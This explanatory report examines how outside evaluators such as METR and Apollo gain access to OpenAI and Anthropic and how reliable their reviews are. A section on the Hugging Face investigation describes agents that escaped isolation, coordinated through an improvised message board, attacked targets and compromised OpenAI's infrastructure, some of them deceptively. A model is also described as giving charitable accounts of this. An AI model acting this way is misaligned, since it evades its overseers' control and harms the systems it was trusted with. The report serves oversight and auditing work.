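Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developer. OpenAI has set out four claims for them to assess:

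- Its training didn't give models an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and records of behaviour its monitors flagged. The claims are specific enough for Apollo to disprove, which is an improvement on asking whether OpenAI is safe.

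METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and it can also reward cheating. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample the model's saved versions, records of its actions and logs from OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, does not yet have an agreed scope.

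Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also intend to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model.

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire's work looks more like expert help than review, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

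As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. All four could be done well and still leave that question unanswered.

| Evaluator | Who chose it | What it may see | Contact with staff | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; redactions in defined categories, which METR may dispute publicly | No end date announced |
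| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Models and records from one large training run | No interviews announced | Findings, subject to redaction | One training run in the first phase |
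| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Researchers who can provide context | Nothing on models used only internally | Six weeks, with eight more intended |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Lessons as the work progresses | No end date announced |

### What employees may tell an evaluator

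OpenAI's terms differ most from Altman's pledge in how they treat conversations. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report on Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

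A further rule limits what Apollo may repeat. If an approved engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because the engineer may have misremembered, and a company should have a chance to correct a mistake before it is published. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to answer. However, when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI will probably be able to guess who spoke. An employee with a serious concern would do better to point Apollo to a document it can find, but that is difficult if Apollo can't access the system that holds it.

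OpenAI told NPR in response that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

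The reply is fair as a defence of a first attempt, and OpenAI let Apollo examine its training data voluntarily. But it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. An ordinary employee can talk to any colleague, read Slack and follow up a rumour without asking permission. OpenAI's assessors can't, whereas the METR team at Anthropic apparently comes much closer to that freedom.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators.

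Both sides therefore seem to agree that the researchers were dismissed over information that reached outsiders, and to disagree about whether sharing it was wrong. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in not letting every employee decide which secrets to share outside the company. If the researchers gave evaluators more than the agreement allowed, OpenAI could have dismissed them for that without any wish to hide a danger. If they only answered questions that the investigation needed answered, the dismissals look like retaliation. Outsiders would need to know what the three shared, and under what rules, to tell which happened.

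All three have criticised the November terms, saying they retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access shortly before Balesni left. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise and getting no good answer. The three may be biased because they have just lost their jobs, but few others have watched these negotiations from inside.

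The dismissals probably make evaluators' work harder, whatever the reason for them. An employee who wonders whether to mention a problem to Apollo now knows of three colleagues who lost their jobs after working with evaluators. METR's proposal for private interviews would help, and so would a written rule protecting anyone who answers an evaluator's question in good faith.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

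METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the risk reports, Anthropic makes an argument about how much danger its models pose, and METR checks the argument, partly against evidence the public can't see. For the first review, METR saw unredacted internal material, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. It judged that the redactions in the public report were justified.

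The review of May 2026 was much less favourable. Anthropic's February report had a section on the risk that its models could automate AI research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence behind this work, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

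Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR wrote an updated review that took account of the expected changes. METR published both versions of the review with an appendix on the differences, and promised another update if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers could compare METR's opinions before and after Anthropic responded. GAO wanted bank regulators to keep their drafts for a similar reason.

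This is a good example of a reviewer finding a problem, reporting it and getting a response, though the response was a revision to a document. A developer with a weak argument for safety can improve the argument or address the risk, and METR's review gave Anthropic a reason to improve the argument.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. The developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, no developer redacted anything important to its conclusions.

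### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows in more detail how access terms shape what a reviewer learns. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both the attack and the conditions under which the reviewers studied it. Two of the reviewers work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a hacking test, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

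OpenAI had requested the analysis, and on 29 July it and the team agreed on seven questions, such as which models had taken part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added one of the seven, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded several other questions that METR had recently said such an investigation could cover, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a broader pattern. The agreement also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were.

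The team looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the limits on the period. In the days after 13 July, agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators couldn't examine this event, which may well have been the more dangerous loss of control.

At first they had two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of what agents had thought and done, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all. Only on the third visit did it provide a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. (The two sets overlapped, and came to about 1,300 in total.)

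The extra data changed the investigators' account. They had thought, for example, that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed hundreds of others. If the work had ended after two days as planned, they would have seen about a fifth of the transcripts, selected by OpenAI, the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back.

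The investigators also couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They had far too much text to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Its accounts of what the agents had done were sometimes too charitable, and one didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

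METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The nonprofit is funded by donations, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments. It could pay for its own computing if it had to, but only OpenAI could provide the 1,300 private transcripts.

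OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level account of the scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they hadn't been able to describe, and they said it hadn't, except where the report noted otherwise. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis, wording and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

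In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They say that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

Reviewers are often tempted to soften findings to keep their access, but few admit it as openly as these did. Their reasoning is also hard to dismiss, because a company that regrets inviting outsiders in can stop doing so, and the public would then know less. But readers cannot tell how much the report changed as a result.

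### Three kinds of redaction right

That same summer, METR and Redwood did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring on less open terms. They gave OpenAI a 61-page private report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions, though they expected more transparency in future work. The public learned that the review had found weaknesses.

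The same evaluators thus worked for the public under two sets of rules at one company. They could warn readers that something important was missing in the case of Hugging Face, but not in the case of the monitoring pilot. Readers therefore can't infer from the lack of a warning in the pilot's summary whether anything important was left out.

METR tested another arrangement at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It had access from 12 August to 29 October to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. The report appeared on 5 November, alongside METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. (It had reviewed that report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings two weeks earlier.)

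METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year.

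Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. A German translation of METR's statement, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

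This matters because much of the missing evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers can fairly comfortably accept an expert's conclusion when any competent expert would reach it, but here another evaluator with the same data might have put the speed-up at 1.4 or 2.5, and no outsider could judge which estimate was more reasonable.

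Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

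The second argument is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since information that would help a rival go faster would also help that rival compete. An outsider with no stake in the company could check whether each redaction was necessary for safety, but under these terms Anthropic decided that itself.

McCandlish also said that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them, so the November report doesn't show how Anthropic will use the narrower redaction right it announced in October. That will be better tested when the six METR employees want to publish something that falls outside the agreed categories but that Anthropic would rather keep private.

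### What a critical report leaves unknown

METR's record is good evidence that a reviewer can embarrass the developer that invited it. It told readers that one of Anthropic's safety arguments was inadequate. In November it reported rapid acceleration while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

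A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have published these things. But in DeAngelo's terms, publishing them shows that the chance of reporting a discovered problem is above zero, but not how far above. Suppose one evaluator finds six problems and publishes all six, while another finds ten and publishes six. Their reports could look identical. To distinguish the two evaluators, a reader would need to know how many problems each had found, and only the evaluator and perhaps the developer know that.

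The four missing problems probably wouldn't be a random selection either. Findings about released products are easy to publish because anyone can check them and they reveal few secrets, while findings about unreleased models or new training methods are more likely to be confidential and may well be more serious. Even accurate published criticism could therefore make a developer look safer than its evaluators think it is.

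A right to disclose redactions partly solves this problem. When METR says that Anthropic removed important evidence, a reader knows to be cautious. But the right doesn't help with evidence the developer never showed the evaluator, questions outside the agreed scope, or wording the evaluator softened before anyone asked it to.

Researchers in Gujarat learned what auditors had left out because engineering colleges measured the same chimneys again. Nobody has yet checked an AI evaluation in this way. A court case might provide a similar check, as the London trial did for Samarco's review board. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. If the case produces records of the other 79, outsiders will be able to judge whether the attack was part of a pattern, one of the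 questions METR and Redwood had agreed not to answer.

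## Can reviewers be independent when they need the developer's compute, data and staff?

An outside evaluator has to ask a developer for its records because, unlike a court, it can't order the developer to hand them over. The evaluator then usually needs the developer's computers to run its tests and the developer's employees to explain what it finds.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for effects of this dependence in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, money and model access behind it. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count evaluators as fully independent only if they can run and repeat their tests.

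An evaluator that rents computers with a grant controls them until the money runs out, but a company that gives an evaluator free credits can usually take them back. For an international exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tests on fraud and phishing. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no public record of Kenya running a model. We can't tell whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone if it had doubted the results.

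### Rationed compute

A developer that supplies the compute can get a more favourable result without editing the findings, by supplying too little. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in one attempt out of fifty. An evaluator with enough compute for only 20 attempts will see no successes about two thirds of the time, and may honestly report that the model can't do it. With 150 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%.

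A developer can also give reviewers too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with more than 20 working days can design tests for the particular model, find bugs in those tests and rerun them. A long evaluation may delay a release, so even a developer with nothing to hide has a commercial reason to keep it short.

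The type of access an evaluator has to the model matters as much as how often they can use it. Charnock and colleagues sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets the evaluator retrain it. If a model fails a test, an evaluator who sees only the answer may not know whether the model couldn't do the task or was refusing to.

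Charnock and colleagues combine these with the amount of background information to define three access levels. They suggest the lowest for minor updates and the highest for models with a large jump in abilities. The levels are meant to fill a gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

The obvious safeguard is a contract that fixes the number of queries, the kind of access and the length of the evaluation before work starts, and bars the developer from reducing them after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough compute to rerun tests, and generous limits on how fast they can send queries. This should be cheap for a company that trains frontier models. But when Anthropic and OpenAI announced their terms in autumn 2026, public attention went mostly to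 what evaluators could see and publish, much less to how much compute they would get. Even a generous contract covers only the models it names, and the developer can decline to sign another.

### Why money can't buy the model

An evaluator with enough donations could rent its own computers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough kind several million dollars a year. METR's recent funding would cover that. But an evaluator can't run a model on its own computers without the weights, and developers don't let those leave their systems.

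Developers have good reasons to withhold model weights from reviewers. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safety guardrails, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that no outside evaluator is known to have received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that the evaluator could keep its test questions secret.

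Public computing facilities also depend on developers to supply their models. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), described a new sealed testbed for evaluating AI models on data that developers haven't seen. It offers a neutral host and common scoring, but developers choose whether to submit their models. A government could build a much larger facility and still have nothing to test if the leading companies didn't take part.

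### Secrets on both sides

Besides stolen weights, developers worry about what evaluators could learn or do with their access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. One who studies the safety filters learns how to get past them, and a version without guardrails could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes employees away from other work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but recommends them only "where appropriate", and in practice the developer usually decides when that is.

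Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, supervised reading rooms and a company employee to coordinate the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators who work in the developer's offices may be less of a security risk than remote ones, because the sensitive material can stay in the building.

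These are reasonable answers to the security objection, but they also let the developer watch the evaluator. A log of the files she opened protects the company against theft, but it also shows what she suspects, perhaps weeks before she is ready to say so. American law gives nuclear inspectors a private office at the plant for a similar reason. METR's staff at Anthropic, by contrast, work on the company's hardware.

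*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. The most important secrets are usually the test questions. If a model has trained on them, its score may rise without the model becoming any safer or more capable. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A leak can easily be accidental, since an evaluator who tests a model over the developer's ordinary connection sends every question to the developer's servers.

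Many developers promise not to keep evaluators' test questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators also plant distinctive text among the questions, which could later reveal that a model had been trained on them. This would expose some broken promises, but only after the questions had lost much of their value.

A developer has a fair claim to see the tests its model failed, so that it can fix the fault or point out a mistake, but it needn't see them until the evaluator has recorded the results. But the evaluator may want to reuse the questions on the next model, and it may have to replace any it reveals.

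### Testing inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave could keep both sides' secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it builds in secret numbers, which the chip later uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. An evaluation then goes roughly as follows:

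1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it.
2. Each side checks the fingerprint against the software it agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. Both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test, and the results go to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.
5. The enclave shuts down and keeps nothing.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of secure enclaves by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, with everybody on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds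 of that, so most of the time went on getting people to approve it.

The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure together, but it couldn't show that either would trust the enclave with something valuable. OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that it had not yet achieved this central goal.

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with questions on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), reports that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the questions.

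The technical report by Trask and colleagues includes more caveats. Their design lets a developer hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out of the enclave. Adapting Gemini to this rule would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the certificate showing what software was running. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and whoever hosts an enclave can always switch it off.

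A more basic problem is that Google was both the developer and the cloud provider in this pilot. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together to break it, so the evaluators were relying partly on the company they were testing. Another company's cloud would have protected them better, though Google might then have worried more about the security of its weights. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, which makes their frankness about these gaps more convincing.

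Enclaves can also have ordinary bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a system that Meta had built to process WhatsApp messages in enclaves without being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the audit found several flaws that undermined users' privacy. Meta has since fixed them.

Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models and ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips, and the 2024 trial's report warned that the timing of messages between them might reveal secrets. Work on deeper access has also begun. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used an enclave to run tools for looking inside GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made this work about a third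 slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and has a commercial interest in the result, but even a test that took twice as long would be practical.

Enclaves are a promising way to keep a developer from watching the tests, but they do much less to stop it from limiting or withdrawing access. An enclave can prove which model it ran, but it can't prove that the developer has no more dangerous model elsewhere, or make the developer submit next year's model.

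### Records the developer can remove first

Tests show what a model does when an evaluator questions it. The evaluator also needs records to find out what the model has done inside the developer's organisation, and there are far too many to read in full.

Suppose a model switches off a safety monitor in one of every 1,000 work sessions, and an evaluator reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is:

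0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

Suppose a behaviour appears in about one in 1,000 of a developer's records, and an evaluator reads 3,000 records chosen at random. She will miss the behaviour only about 5% of the time. If the developer first removes nine tenths of the incriminating records, the behaviour appears in about one in 10,000, and the same sample misses it about 74% of the time. If the developer removes all of them, she could read every remaining record and find nothing. In each case she could truthfully report that she had found no incidents in 3,000 randomly chosen records.

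Records can go missing without any dishonesty. A system may delete old logs automatically, or an engineer may select the files that look relevant and overlook the rest. OpenAI's first set of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators, for example, left out most of what the investigators later saw.

An evaluator's right to choose which sessions to examine helps only if she knows which sessions exist. A developer could number every session as it begins and send her a daily fingerprint of the list, which would no longer match the list if anyone changed an entry. The evaluator could then pick numbers at random, and the developer would have to explain any missing session. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs and, for the most demanding audits, tamper-evident records across the whole company. Such records reveal later changes, but not activity that someone kept out of the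 log from the start.

Compute accounting could catch some of that activity, because training a large model takes a great deal of processing. For example, a hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. It shows the evaluator records of training runs, experiments and customer use that total 190 million. The remaining 26 million could easily accommodate a training run on 10,000 chips for 60 days, which would need 14.4 million. Idle chips and sloppy bookkeeping may explain the gap, but the evaluator can now ask the developer to account for it.

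Nobody can yet reliably verify a developer's figures for its training runs. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging and expect less thorough audits to rely on the company's figures without checking them. Verification will work better for large runs than for small ones, but a developer might remove a model's guardrails with a fairly small run.

In the meantime, evaluators can rerun some of the developer's tests to see if they get the results it reported, or compare its private documents with its public statements. They can also compare the statistical patterns in a model's answers with those of the released product, to check that the developer gave them the right model.

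### When the developer refuses

Developers will still refuse some requests. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. When the reason is inadequate, Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the evaluator draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as grounds to doubt the developer's claim.

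Suppose a developer says that its monitoring ran without interruption in July but won't supply the logs or explain why. An evaluator that draws an adverse inference would write that it doesn't accept the claim. Otherwise, it might write that monitoring was outside the scope of its review, and most readers would pass over the sentence. If Samarco's board had treated the missing stability analysis at Fundão this way, it would have had to assume that the setback might be unstable until somebody showed otherwise.

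Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing as a precedent. An auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but doesn't presume that the accounts are false. This approach seems about right for AI too. A developer's refusal to share evidence is a good reason not to vouch for its claim, but it is weaker evidence that the claim is untrue, since the developer may be hiding a profitable training method rather than a danger.

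An evaluator could also abuse the rule by demanding everything and then condemning each refusal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an arbitrator to settle disagreements. The arbitrator would have to be quick, because a dispute that is still unresolved when the model is released has the same effect as a refusal. Apollo's right to report OpenAI's refusals is already a step towards adverse inference.

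### What employees know

Many of the most useful facts about a safety programme are never logged. For example, an engineer may know that her team ignores a certain alarm because it goes off forty times a day. A developer can keep this from an evaluator by choosing which staff the evaluator interviews, or by having a manager sit in.

Brundage and colleagues ask only for interviews with key staff in the least thorough audits. More thorough audits would include people from safety, security, policy and product teams, and the most thorough would allow interviews at short notice. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. If the company's own risk team can join a meeting or read a messaging channel, the evaluator should be able to as well. This standard makes exclusions easy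 to spot, but it won't help if managers withhold information from their own risk team.

As with Apollo's requests for attestation, a follow-up question can reveal who spoke, even if the interview was private. Interviewing thirty people, including many with nothing to report, would make the source harder to identify. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for employees who reveal unaccounted compute.

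### Evaluators with shares and old colleagues

Evaluators often know the developer's staff because they used to work with them. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would review. Most of these companies are private, so a former employee who wants to sell her shares may not be able to do so quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's leader from directly owning shares in the developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

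They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Reviewers who had to wait before joining the developer would not soften a report in the hope of being hired the next month. A wait for former employees would keep them from judging their friends' work, but it would also deprive a small field of valuable expertise. An engineer who left last spring may understand the company's monitoring system better than anyone else outside it, and much of what she knows will be out of date in two years.

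Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent former employees could help with a narrow technical task without leading the audit. They acknowledge that the leader might then be a figurehead while the former employee does the real work, and suggest having lead auditors sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. This seems a sensible compromise, because the former employee can explain how the monitor works and someone with no shares or old friends at the company can decide whether it is good enough.

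Developers' worry that rivals will learn their secrets is harder to settle, because an evaluator can't forget what she learned at the last company. Banning evaluators from working for more than one developer would protect secrets but lose useful comparisons. An evaluator who has examined four companies can tell that one has unusually weak monitoring, which she might take for normal if she knew only that company.

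METR instead limits what its own staff know. According to METR, it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model produces. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, trains new staff with mock questioning, and keeps a log of slips. Even a calendar entry can leak information, because a meeting's name may appear on a screen outside the room.

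Under METR's policy, staff should also not comment on developers based on private information, and should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. This is prudent, because denying that a company has an ability can reveal as much as confirming it. But as a result, the outsiders who know most about these companies say little about them except in official reports, which the companies can usually redact.

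### Minimum conditions and four levels of assurance

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, turned some of these safeguards into a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible independent evaluation needs:

- enough technical access, which means at least open-ended queries and ideally a look at the model's internals;
- enough compute to explore and to repeat tests;
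- enough time;
- freedom for the evaluator to decide the scope and methods and how to present the results.

Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay also can't depend on what it finds, and it must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

Evaluators can cite the standard in negotiations, but it requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluation is about and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify when queries alone are enough. Adan and colleagues also note that AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation. A developer could therefore meet every condition this year and shut the evaluator out the next.

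Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which describe how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | When it might be feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, through queries, and a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
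| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, compute records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in records they didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All models inside and out, and any system, process or decision | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
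| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records throughout the company, with unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet, and the dates in the table assume that significant investment begins soon. Some of the obstacles are technical, such as the need for reliable compute accounting. Others concern the auditor's authority. A level 3 auditor could examine anything it was worried about, and no developer has offered that much access.

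Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in audits becoming more common. Still, they are candid about how little the lower levels can establish. An auditor at level 2 assumes that the records it samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. It would probably catch a careless developer, but not one that had removed incriminating sessions before the sample was drawn.

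METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closest to level 2. It resembles level 3 in that METR takes no money from Anthropic and the company has announced no end date, but METR can't examine the model's architecture, as it could at level 3. With this kind of access, an evaluator could confirm that a developer followed its own safety procedure before releasing a particular model, but couldn't rule out the existence of another model that nobody had mentioned.

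## Who other than the developer could appoint and pay AI reviewers?

In an experimental scheme in Gujarat, factories neither chose nor paid their auditors. Nobody has built a similar scheme for frontier AI, so evaluators rely on funding from donors, governments and sometimes the developers themselves. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic still chose it as a reviewer.

### Where evaluators get their money

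METR gets almost all of its funding from donations, and it raised its $71 million in commitments within six months. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at TED, the conference organiser), the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also given it money, and it earns a little by advising the European Union's AI Office. AI companies let METR use their models for free, which it does for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

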